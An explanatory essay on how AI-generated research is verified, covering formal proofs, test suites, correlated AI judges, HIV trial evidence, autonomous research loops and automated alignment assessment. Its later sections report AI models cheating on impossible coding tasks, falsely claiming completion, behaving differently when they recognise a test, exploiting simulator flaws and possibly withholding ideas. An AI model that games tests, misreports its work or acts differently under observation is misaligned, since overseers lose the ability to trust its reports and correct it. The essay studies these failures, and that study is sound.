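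OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five physicists chaired by David Gross. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, describe checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched those in standard use. On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied, though its members did not claim to fully understand the written proof.

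The committee's experience supports the critics. Douglas and colleagues later said that a computer can settle whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. OpenAI had offered a formal theorem as the test of its claim, but the committee found it slightly too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Anyone who relied only on Lean's check of the original theorem would have missed this weakness. The committee's members therefore wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed.

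The mathematician and physics blogger Peter Woit has a different objection. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he rejects the claim that OpenAI has solved half of the prize problem, citing a passage in the official description, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* by Jaffe and Witten, that excludes existence proofs based only on compactness.

A mathematician can study the theory in a finite box and ask what happens as the box grows. A compactness argument shows that the results stay within bounds that force some selection of them to converge, but the limit may depend on the selection. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … stays between 0 and 1, but its odd-numbered terms converge to 0 and its even-numbered terms to 1. According to Woit, a compactness argument is acceptable under the official description only if the proof also establishes properties of the limit, such as a mass gap and the axioms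 of quantum field theory. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that the accompanying paper leaves open both the mass gap and whether the infinite-volume limit is unique.

The committee's tests were meant to show that the theory constructed is Yang–Mills theory, not only that some limit exists. That weakens Woit's case if those tests cover the properties the official description requires. But the committee's statement of 25 November doesn't mention the prize, though committee member Arthur Jaffe co-wrote the official description. Lean can't settle this part of the dispute, because it concerns how to read the prize rules. In an earlier post, *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), Woit wondered what it means for the infinite-volume limit to exist if nobody knows enough about it to tell whether it has a mass gap.

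A theorem can also prove less than its name suggests, depending on how its terms are defined. Washburn (2025), in *New Member*, announced a 9,250-line Lean proof of both existence and the mass gap, with no `sorry` and no extra axioms. The final theorem, `yang_mills_existence_and_mass_gap`, depends on Washburn's own framework, Recognition Science. It would settle the physicists' question only if his definitions matched theirs. Physicists still regarded the mass gap as open in November 2026.

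### Bugs in verified software

Users of a program rely on more than what has been proved about it. The bugs that Kiran Gopinathan found in lean-zip, the compression program, were in code that its proof didn't cover. Certain input could make the parser run out of memory, and Lean's runtime could write beyond the memory set aside for it. The theorem about compression was still true, so some programmers objected to calling these bugs in verified code. But people who run lean-zip also run the parser and the runtime.

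A dispute over the cryptographic library libcrux concerned errors in the specification. In February 2026 the firm Symbolic Software reported five vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries from CE Labs. In one library, a message counter could return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages and make the program reuse numbers that must never repeat. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. It attributed one fault to a fallback routine and another to an unverified wrapper.

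Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* responded with three more errors, this time in the specifications and proofs. The simplest concerns ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging secret keys, which stores some numbers in a compressed form of d bits. To decompress such a number, x, a program multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Adding half the divisor and then rounding down has the same effect, so the correct formula is

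⌊(3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. CE Labs' specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. That number belongs in the formula for compression, which divides by 3,329. With d = 4 and x = 0, the specification gives 104 instead of 0.

The program itself used the correct formula, so an attempt to prove that it met the specification should have failed. Engineers would then have had to work out whether the program or the specification was wrong, which is a small case of Duhem's problem. But the build was set to accept the relevant proof without checking it. The second error was a missing step in the specification of encryption. The third was a false lemma that 12-bit numbers always fit into one bit, which also went unchecked under the default settings.

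None of these three errors made the running program compute a wrong answer, so CE Labs can fairly say that they were not bugs in the code. But Symbolic Software reports that the project's status page listed the affected parts as fully verified, and code shouldn't be called verified when the build has skipped the proof.

### Passing tests and acceptable code

Most software has no formal specification, so developers rely on tests. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, examines how well such tests match maintainers' judgement. It uses a benchmark in which models try to fix real problems in open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

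The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. To adjust for this inconsistency between reviews, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

The tests missed real faults in some of the rejected changes, which did not solve the original problem or broke other code. In other cases, the maintainers objected to the quality of the code, for example because it was wordy or did not follow the project's conventions. Those objections matter to the people who will maintain the code, but some are hard to turn into a test.

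The tests rarely made the opposite mistake of rejecting a valid fix. METR found this for only one of the 27 problems covered by a small sample of failed changes. The models in the study were released between 2024 and late 2025 and had a single attempt without feedback. Newer models that can revise their work may do much better.

### Closing the gap

People can test a specification on cases where they already know the answer. Decompressing zero should give zero, so a single test of x = 0 with d = 4 would have exposed the ML-KEM error. But a few tests can easily miss a mistake. With d = 11, the wrong formula gives the right answers for x = 0 and x = 1 and first fails at x = 2, where it gives 4 instead of 3.

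A new mathematical definition may have few known cases to test it against. Experts can then ask what a correct definition should imply, as the Yang–Mills committee did, and Andrew Sutherland did for the Riemann hypothesis. Such tests can expose a definition that is too weak, but someone still has to choose the tests.

Two teams can also formalise a claim separately and try to prove that their versions are equivalent. If one team has left out a condition, the attempt should reveal the difference. Agreement is weaker evidence if both teams worked from the same ambiguous sentence, used the same AI model or took definitions from the same library, because they may then share a mistake.

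Keeping a separate copy of a theorem's statement can at least prevent an AI system from changing the claim while trying to prove it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote all the Lean code. The theorem supports a result about what someone can verify by questioning powerful computers that share quantum entanglement. A program confirmed that the theorem the agents had proved matched the separate copy. The program could not check whether that copy matched the original paper, so one of that paper's authors and the project team read the final statement and every definition it depends on.

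People can skip the proof if they check the final statement in this way. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) does this for a result in geometry. The project's 240,000 lines of Lean certify the symmetry statement behind the main result without following every step of the published proof. The Lean theorem takes results from earlier papers as hypotheses, so a reader has to trust those results as well as understand the statement.

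Reading the statement is much easier when its definitions are familiar, as Mathlib's were for the Riemann hypothesis. For Yang–Mills theory, five experts took about two weeks to convince themselves that the formal theorem expressed the intended claim. The advocates' case is therefore strong for established mathematics but weaker for new theories, whose definitions people have had less time to test. It is weaker still for ordinary software, because maintainers may recognise a bad change without having written down the rule it breaks.

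## Which checks are most reliable, and do they add up?

Many theories, like OpenAI's Yang–Mills result, go through several kinds of checks, so it helps to know how reliable each one is and how reliable they are together.

### From proof to opinion

Ding and colleagues rank eight kinds of check from strongest to weakest:

1. a formal verifier, such as a proof assistant
2. a test that a computer can run, such as trying a program on new inputs
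3. a physical measurement or a simulator
4. a comparison with cited sources
5. a stand-in for quality, such as a score from a trained model
6. a human expert's judgement
7. agreement between AI agents, or logs of what they did
8. an AI model's own opinion

Checks can be compared on two criteria: whether passing the check implies that the claim is true, and whether a system can pass without being right. A proof assistant does well on both, apart from rare kernel bugs. Testing a formula against new data is hard to cheat, but many formulas may fit the same data, so a pass doesn't show that the formula is the true law. A citation can be genuine and still not support the conclusion. An AI model's opinion does badly on both, because the model may share the author's mistake or like the author's style.

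This ranking is a sensible guide to how independent a check is from the system being checked, but a rougher guide to which verdicts are correct. Simulators rank level with physical measurements, although a simulator can match past data for the wrong reasons. Experts rank sixth, but when a First Proof referee found a counterexample to a lemma, the lemma was false regardless of how reliable referees are in general.

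### Strong checks of small claims

A piece of research usually makes several claims, and Ding and colleagues apply their ranking to each separately. When an AI system proves a theorem in Lean, the proof gets the strongest kind of check, but the claim that the Lean statement matches the original conjecture may depend on a model's assessment. In a robotic laboratory, an instrument can confirm that a reaction worked without testing the AI system's explanation of why. Ding and colleagues warn that readers often find the other claims more credible because of the best-checked one.

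A weak check of the doubtful part of a theory can be worth more than a proof of the safe part. Suppose a theory is true only if two independent claims are both true, one 90% likely and the other 30% likely. The theory is then 27% likely, and proving the likelier claim raises that only to 30%. Suppose instead that the doubtful claim gets a mediocre check, which passes true claims 90% of the time and false ones 30% of the time. If the claim passes, its probability rises to 56% and the theory's to 51%, even with the likelier claim unproved. A strict check of a small claim is still worth running when that claim has a real chance of being false, because one false claim makes the whole theory false.

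In *Are RCTs the gold standard?*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright separates methods that "clinch" a conclusion from methods that only "vouch" for it. An ideal randomised controlled trial (RCT) clinches its conclusion, because the conclusion follows logically once the trial's assumptions hold. But the conclusion is only that the treatment caused the outcome in at least some of the participants. If a drug raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points in people with a certain gene and lowers it by 10 in everyone else, a trial in which 60% have the gene will find an average gain of 2 points. In a country where only 40% have it, the same drug would lower the chance of recovery by an average of 2 points.

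Cartwright adds that a logical argument can make its conclusion no more certain than its weakest premise. Several fairly safe premises can also make a weak argument, since ten independent premises that are each 95% likely have only about a 60% chance of all being true. She concludes that no method is best for every question, which is a good reason not to choose a check by its rank alone.

### The checks compared

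In the table, a "pass" for a counterexample search means that the search found nothing.

| Check | Claims it can reach | What a pass shows | What a failure shows | Main source of error | Cost | Judgement still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Mathematics, algorithms, software | The formal statement follows from the axioms | This proof doesn't work, though the claim may be true | The statement doesn't say what people meant | High for people, falling fast with AI; cheap to recheck | Does the statement match the theory? |
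| Model checking | Designs and programs described as states | The property holds in every state the search covered | A sequence of steps that breaks the property | The model differs from the real system | Days or weeks to write a model by hand; computing can grow exponentially | What to model and which properties matter |
| Counterexample search | General claims | Little, unless the search was exhaustive or the tests were a fair sample | The claim is false as worded | Rare failures that the search misses | Minutes to decades to find; often minutes to confirm | Is the idea wrong, or only the wording? |
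| Simulation | Processes too slow or large for experiments | The mechanism is enough to produce the pattern | Something in the model or its inputs is probably wrong | Tuning, and errors that cancel out | Usually less than a large trial | Which assumptions and comparisons to use |
| Causal analysis | Effects that existing records can reveal | An effect, if the assumptions hold | No clear effect, or a faulty assumption | Unrecorded confounders | Low if good records exist | What influences what |
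| Experiment | Things researchers can change and measure | An effect in the cases tested | The theory or an auxiliary assumption is wrong, or the test was too small | Chance, selective reporting, misread measurements | Often months or years | What the result means elsewhere |
| Human criticism | Almost anything, including importance | Reviewers found no fault they thought fatal | Depends on the objection they give | Missed errors and disagreement | Scarce expert time | Nearly all of it |
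| Judge model | Almost anything in writing | The model recognised no serious fault | A possible fault for somebody to confirm | Missed omissions, false alarms, bias towards a style | Can be under a dollar a paper | What to ask, and which criticisms are right |

Mathematicians unsure of a conjecture have good reason to try both a proof and a search for counterexamples, since each is conclusive only if it succeeds. The resources each check needs affect which to run first. In the opening section's example, 135 of the 1,000 theories passed the check, so a second check that needs more resources would have to be run on only those 135.

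### Two checks with the same blind spot

If two checks each pass 5% of false theories, and their errors are independent, both will pass 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them.

Now suppose that 2% of false theories exploit a blind spot common to both checks, and so always pass both. Each check still passes 5% of false theories overall. Let x be the share that each check passes among the other 98%. Then

0.02 + 0.98x = 0.05

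so x = 0.0306. If the checks' errors are independent on those other theories, the share of all false theories that passes both checks is

0.02 + 0.98x² = 0.0209

or about 2.1%, eight times as many as before. A third check with the same blind spot would barely help, because at least 2% would still get through. Three fully independent checks would pass only 0.0125%.

The shared blind spot makes theories that pass both checks much less trustworthy. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 theories are true, and that each check independently passes 90% of the true ones. Together, the two checks pass 81 true theories. If their errors are independent, they also pass about 2 false ones, so 97% of the theories that pass are true. If they share the blind spot, they pass about 19 false ones, so 81% of the theories that pass are true. With one check alone, 67% are true, so the second check still helps, but it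 raises the number of true theories lost from 10 to 19.

Nuclear engineers face this problem with backup equipment, since a flood may disable every pump at once. The US regulator, the NRC, describes a simple model in which a share β of a component's failures comes from causes that disable the whole group. If a pump fails with probability Q, both of two pumps fail with probability about βQ + ((1 − β)Q)². Setting Q to 5% and β to 40% gives 2.1% again. The NRC's plant models use a more detailed version, which allows for causes that disable only part of the group.

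### How independent are AI judges?

The errors of the two checks in the example have a correlation of 0.39, where 0 means no association and 1 means that they always err together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the same average correlation among nine language models from seven families. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. For n judges with average correlation ρ, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent votes:

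n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The effective number of independent judges can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6, however many are added, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the questions, but if their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, while independence would imply 99.99%. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so some answers counted as wrong may be reasonable responses to ambiguous questions. But the correlation was much higher than shared difficulty alone would produce, and the result was similar on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

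Better models aren't necessarily more independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each was 91% to 93% accurate on one set of questions, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five small open-weight models made different errors, but more of them. Adding them to a panel of six leading models doubled the equivalent number of independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right only 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

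Even using a different type of AI system as a second check may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automatic grader. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. This might be because of shared training, or because the human graders followed unwritten conventions.

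*JuryProbe* (2026) describes a more promising way to check facts. The method estimates when all the models on a panel of judges are likely to have missed the same false claim, then has those approvals checked against sources. A document that contradicts the claim can expose the shared mistake.

All these figures describe accidental errors. As with two proof kernels, a deliberate attack could make both checks fail together more often.

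### One theory and three kinds of check

Checks of different kinds are less likely to miss the same errors. For example, researchers used simulation, causal analysis and experiments to test the theory that treating people with HIV stops them from passing it on. The treatment, antiretroviral drugs, greatly reduces the amount of virus in the body. The ambitious version was that testing every adult and immediately treating everyone infected would nearly end new infections.

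The first check on this policy was a simulation. In 2009 Reuben Granich and colleagues, several of them at the World Health Organization, modelled its effects in South Africa. In *Highly active antiretroviral treatment for the prevention of HIV transmission*, they estimate that each infected person would infect about seven others without treatment, and assume that cutting transmission by a factor of more than eight would end the epidemic. *When to start antiretroviral treatment?* reports their forecast that new infections would fall below one per 1,000 people a year within ten years of full implementation.

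No experiment could have covered a whole country for that long, but the forecast depended heavily on its assumptions. *HIV treatment for prevention* describes other models in which people took more risks once treatment was available, and the epidemic kept growing. *Elimination of HIV in South Africa through Expanded Access to Antiretroviral Therapy* compares simple and detailed models of the same policy. In the simplest model, the policy prevented 1,800 infections per 100,000 people a year. In the most detailed, it prevented only 100, partly because existing treatment programmes were already ending the epidemic. Elimination was also likely to take three times as long as Granich's team had predicted.

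The randomised trial HPTN 052 tested the central assumption directly and found in 2011 that early HIV treatment cut transmission between partners by 96%, according to *HPTN 071 (PopART)*. This was a strong check of a narrow claim, but the researchers monitored the couples closely, so the trial could not show how many people in an ordinary town would get tested and keep taking their pills.

Causal analysis helped to fill that gap. *Antiretroviral Therapy to Prevent HIV Acquisition in Serodiscordant Couples* followed couples in rural South Africa in which one partner had HIV. Treating that partner was associated with a 77% lower risk of infection for the other. *Opportunities and Challenges in HIV Treatment as Prevention Research* reports that, in the same region, each extra percentage point of treatment coverage in the surrounding community was associated with a 1.4% lower risk for an uninfected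 person. These figures come from everyday life, but places with better treatment may differ in other ways that also reduce infections.

Random assignment of whole communities deals with that objection. *Impact of a universal testing and treatment intervention on HIV incidence* reports the largest such trial, PopART, which covered 21 communities in Zambia and South Africa. Some received home testing with immediate treatment for everyone infected, some received home testing with treatment under local guidelines, and the rest received usual care.

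| Group | Infected people with the virus suppressed | New infections compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Home testing, immediate treatment | 72% | 7% lower (from 26% lower to 18% higher) |
| Home testing, local guidelines | 68% | 30% lower (from 45% to 12% lower) |
| Usual care | 60% | – |

The theory doesn't predict this order, since the group with more suppression should have had fewer infections. Some of the difference is probably chance, because treatment coverage ended up almost equal in the two home-testing groups (81% and 80%).

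In the records from rural South Africa, each extra percentage point of the whole community with detectable virus was associated with a 6.3% higher risk of infection. About 21.5% of adults in the PopART communities had HIV, so the suppression rates imply that the share of adults with detectable virus was 2.5 percentage points lower with immediate treatment than with usual care, and 1.6 points lower with treatment under local guidelines. That suggests reductions in new infections of roughly 14% and 9%. The calculation is crude, because it applies a result from one place to others, but it shows why the trial could not be expected to reproduce Granich's forecast, since the communities with usual care were also treating many people.

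*Projected outcomes of universal testing and treatment in a generalised HIV epidemic* reports that two of the four community trials found reductions in new infections of 20% to 30%, and two found no significant effect. The narrow claim, that treatment prevents sexual transmission when it keeps the virus undetectable, is now secure. *Community‐ and individual‐level correlates of HIV incidence in HPTN 071 (PopART)* describes the risk in that case as negligible. The claim that universal testing and treatment would nearly end new infections is much less certain, and its weakest premise is that health services can find and treat enough people.

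The trials lasted only a few years, so the PopART researchers returned to simulation to estimate the longer-term effects. Their projections start from what happened in the trial communities, so they can't independently confirm the trial's result.

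## How far can an automated system act without supervision?

In the HIV research, people decided at each stage which results to believe and what to test next, but a closed-loop system has to make those decisions itself. How much of this work people can leave to the system depends largely on which of its conclusions it can check.

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) that an AI system can build up and keep knowledge only as far as it can verify that knowledge for itself. Otherwise people have to find and correct its mistakes, so it can't grow beyond what they can keep track of.

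One of his examples was chess. Programmers wrote rules for early chess programs to cover different kinds of positions, and the rules interfered with each other as their number grew. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, searched ahead instead, so it could check that a move led to a good position. But it had no way to check its formula for scoring positions, which people had tuned by hand, whereas the backgammon program TD-Gammon could improve its own. A system may therefore be able to check some of its knowledge but not the rest.

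Language models count against the strongest reading of Sutton's principle. They learned from far more text than anyone could monitor, without verifying it, and much of what they learned is correct. The principle works better as a guide to where AI improves fastest. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by O'Reilly, says a neural network can learn to do a verifiable task extremely well. Many of AI's most striking results have come in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked quickly.

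### An argument for a limit

Sutton's principle suggests that a system can act safely without supervision only if its checks have known error rates. Some claims can be checked only by critics relying heavily on judgement, and the critics' error rate on those claims is high or unknown. A system therefore can't safely act alone on anything that depends on such claims.

The premise about known error rates is too strong, because it ignores what a mistake costs. Suppose an action is wrong with probability q, a mistake costs L, and a review that costs c would catch a share d of mistakes. The review saves dqL on average, so it is worth paying for only if

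dqL > c

A review can save at most the cost of the mistake it catches, so if a mistake costs less than a review, the review is never worthwhile, whatever the error rate. If fixing a bad file name takes $2 of someone's time and checking it first takes $5, the system may as well name files without review. But if a mistake costs $1 million and a $1,000 review catches 90% of mistakes, the review pays for itself once the error rate exceeds 0.11%. Anyone who wants to skip that review needs good evidence that the error rate is below that threshold.

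Some claims can be checked only by judgement, but these claims change over time. Astronomers in the 1590s had no observation that could decide between Brahe and Copernicus, but James Bradley found one in the 1720s. A later discovery like this doesn't help a system that has to act before the test exists. It is hard to imagine a mechanical test for other claims, such as that a definition captures the intended idea or that a problem is worth solving.

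The premise about critics' error rates is well supported where researchers have measured them. Journal reviewers and judge models both missed many planted errors. But researchers can plant an error only when they know the right answer. Nobody knows in advance whether a claim such as "this line of research will succeed" is right, so its critics' error rate can stay unknown for decades.

The conclusion also limits only the actions that depend on an uncheckable claim. For example, an AI model that can't tell whether a conjecture matters can still prove it. The argument doesn't show that a human supervisor would do better, since the supervisor may have to rely on judgement alone. Supervision helps if the person makes different mistakes from the system, or can stop an action before it does harm.

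### Long chains of steps

An error rate that is acceptable for one step may be far too high for a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each depending on the ones before, and each has an independent 1% chance of containing an undetected error. The chance that all 100 are right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37

Raising this to 90% would require an error rate per step of about 0.1%. An extra check at every step would be enough if it caught nine in ten of the remaining errors.

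The same arithmetic shows why the proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed a proof assistant. If each of its 17 million lines had a one-in-a-million chance of an undetected error, the proof would contain about 17 such errors on average, and the chance of having none would be less than 1 in 20 million.

Research can often tolerate more error than this, because one error does not always ruin the result and a later experiment may expose it. Errors do more damage when a system retrains on the results it has accepted. As true discoveries become rarer, false ones may start to outnumber them, which is the contamination trap in the NOVA model.

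Avestimehr and colleagues also use the model to show how a system can get stuck on its early results. Each round of retraining raises the odds that the system will produce a result it has already accepted rather than one it hasn't found. If those odds double each round, they grow 1,024-fold in ten rounds, whether or not the accepted result is true.

Their remedy is to pull the system back in each round towards a fixed starting point, for example by mixing in the original training data. Let A be the logarithm of the accepted result's advantage, η the boost from one round of retraining, and λ the strength of the pull. Then

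new A = (A + η) / (1 + λ)

and A levels off at η/λ. With a doubling in each round (η = ln 2) and λ = 0.5, the advantage never exceeds four. The system therefore keeps exploring, but the pull doesn't remove a false result that it has already accepted. People can help by checking results, suggesting where to look or adding discoveries of their own. Real training is much more complicated than this model, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

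Few existing closed loops contain a check that could catch such errors. Ding and colleagues classed nine of the 24 research systems they examined as closed loops. Seven of these reran their steps mechanically, and for an eighth there was only the developers' claim, with no outside check. CAMEO, the alloy-searching system from 2020, was the only one with an externally validated check inside the loop, and it predates research agents built on language models. The count is rough because it relies on what developers chose to publish, and because the survey's two coders agreed less about autonomy than about which files a team had released.

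### The load on reviewers

If a system can't be trusted to accept its own results, people have to review them. Suppose it produces 1,000 candidates, of which 50 are true, and a filter passes 90% of the true ones. If the filter also passes 10% of the false ones, experts receive 140 candidates, 45 true and 95 false. If it passes only 1% of the false ones, they receive about 55.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a general formula for this load. With p as the share of candidates that are true, t as the pass rate of true ones and f as the false acceptance rate, the number of reviews per true result is

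1 + (1 − p)f / (pt)

This gives 3.1 reviews per true result for the first filter and 1.2 for the second. If only 5 candidates in 1,000 were true, the first filter would require 23 reviews per true result. So as true results become rarer, a filter has to improve just to keep the experts' workload per true result the same.

OSVerify tries to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while wrongly rejecting very few valid ones. One model looks for possible errors in the whole solution, then in smaller and smaller parts of it. Another model decides whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The idea is that confirming a particular error is easier than finding one. Its developers tested it on mathematics problems with known answers, which they hid from the models, and deliberately used fairly weak models. The table shows the share of invalid solutions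 that gpt-oss-120b rejected when the cut-off was set so that it wrongly rejected at most 5% of the valid ones.

| Method | Competition problems (Putnam100) | Research-level problems (FirstProof-Eval) |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | 38% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 58% |
| OSVerify with extra training | 90% | 62% |

Across all the team's tests, OSVerify cut the number of invalid solutions people had to review by an average of 46% compared with voting, or 57% with extra training. It also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints the team gave it.

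Filtering solutions with OSVerify saves reviewers a lot of work but doesn't replace them. Even after extra training, OSVerify passed 38% of the invalid solutions to research-level problems. If one solution in ten were valid, only about 22% of the solutions that passed would be valid. Nie and colleagues accept this because experts review whatever passes, while a valid solution that is rejected may never be recovered. A system acting alone would need to put rejecting invalid solutions ahead of keeping valid ones. It would also need to set its cut-off without knowing which solutions were valid. The team mostly leaves this problem aside but suggests estimating the cut-off from a small sample.

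Outside mathematics, reviewing a result may mean running an experiment. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT of 637 scientists. Of these, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Among those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

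A longer backlog of hypotheses may not contain more good ideas. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, says in Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. Somebody still has to judge which to test first, because an easy experiment may yield little information, while an expensive one may fail or turn out to be very valuable.

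Simulation can reduce the number of ideas waiting to be tested by experiment. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, recommend simulations as filters but not as substitutes for experiments, partly because AI agents are good at finding flaws in a simulator that let them score well without solving the real problem. They expect fields that can check results by computer to advance faster than others. Physical testing can cost far more than computer checks, and one estimate they cite puts the cost of bringing a new drug to market at $2.6 billion.

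Even in theoretical computer science, where most results are proofs, reviewers are under pressure. In 2026 the field's STOC conference offered authors feedback on their papers before submission from a tool based on Google's Gemini, according to STOC's *Experimental Program*. The 2027 committee limited each author to five submissions, made the submissions public under their authors' names, and required a video of an author explaining each paper. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Despite the new rules, the public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in earlier years. Reviewers still have to check whether a proof is right, even when the video shows that an author understands it.

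### When human judgement is flawed too

AI companies hope to automate alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In one version of the plan, AI agents study how to align their successor, and researchers use the evidence to estimate how likely the successor is to be secretly pursuing its own goal. If the estimate is low enough, they deploy the successor, which then helps assess the next model.

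Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this plan could fail even if no agent tries to deceive anyone, because it depends on tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people make systematic errors in judging. These tasks include deciding what a laboratory test implies about a model's behaviour in the world, and combining many results that share assumptions or methods. Even if every result is right, the overall estimate could be badly wrong if somebody treats evidence with a common weakness as independent.

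Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI agent's errors to be harder to spot. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for, such as naming a file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

Scientists can usually recover from bad judgement. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, until Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. But if people deploy a dangerous AI system because of a mistaken safety assessment, they may not be able to correct the mistake. The risk of such a mistake also accumulates over successive models, as it does over a long chain of steps.

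So far this argument rests mainly on how research works rather than on measured failures of safety assessments. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, so the tests don't show how many a reviewer would miss in harder research.

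Griffin (2026) describes a different obstacle in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. The most direct test of a claim may be too dangerous to run. A doctor can learn most about a drug by giving it to patients, but the patients may die. Testing it on cells in a dish is safer but less informative. Developers can try a model and measure whether it is more capable or profitable, because they can survive a failure. But they can't release a superintelligent system to find out whether it is safe, then fix it after a catastrophe.

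The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a more hopeful analysis in 2025. He classifies research by how people can evaluate it, not by how much original thought it requires. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could evaluate it with mathematics and observations. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is similar, and that people have a fairly good record of evaluating such work. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve the same evaluation problems in other sciences. He is more worried about questions that neither experiments nor formal methods can address. Still, he is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an AI system as good at alignment research as the best human experts without first resolving those questions. He thinks this would be much harder if the AI system were deliberately withholding its best ideas.

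One objection is that people can often confirm a flaw that an AI model points out, but not its report that nothing is missing. Judge models already have this problem on a small scale, since every system in Litvak's test missed some statements he had deleted. Carlsmith can fairly reply that the problem isn't specific to alignment. His case is strongest for individual experiments but weaker for the overall safety assessment, because somebody still has to judge how the experiments fit together.

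### A risk report that nobody can settle by testing

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much can depend on that judgement. In it, the company claims that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally and has not yet been noticed is "very unlikely". A model is misaligned if it pursues goals or behaves in ways that nobody intended. The company gives four supporting arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the way it trained the current models, and tests of those models. By themselves, two of the arguments support only "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely".

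Together, the arguments can justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them alone, but only if they don't share a blind spot. No experiment can directly measure how much their blind spots overlap, because nobody has a set of advanced models already known to be safe or dangerous.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

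More tests would help, but they wouldn't remove the need for judgement. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet, so it combines fixed tests, observation of models in training and use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI expected models to behave better when they knew about a test, but it found that models prone to "metagaming", or reasoning about how a test will judge them, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests were still informative, because models that did better in them also tended to do better in use.

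More access doesn't remove the need for judgement either. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR received extensive internal data from Anthropic on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts this drawback but says publishing the details could help other companies speed up too.

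The same evidence can also be reassuring on one question and worrying on another. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but says the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Working within the limit

Splitting a hard question into parts that people or models can check, as OSVerify and debate do, can reduce the need for judgement. This works best when there is a fixed rule for combining the parts. For example, a proof is valid if every step is valid. A safety assessment has no such rule, and Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods, including debate, lack a good way to combine evidence whose errors may be related. Splitting can still expose a faulty part, which may be enough to reject a bad assessment.

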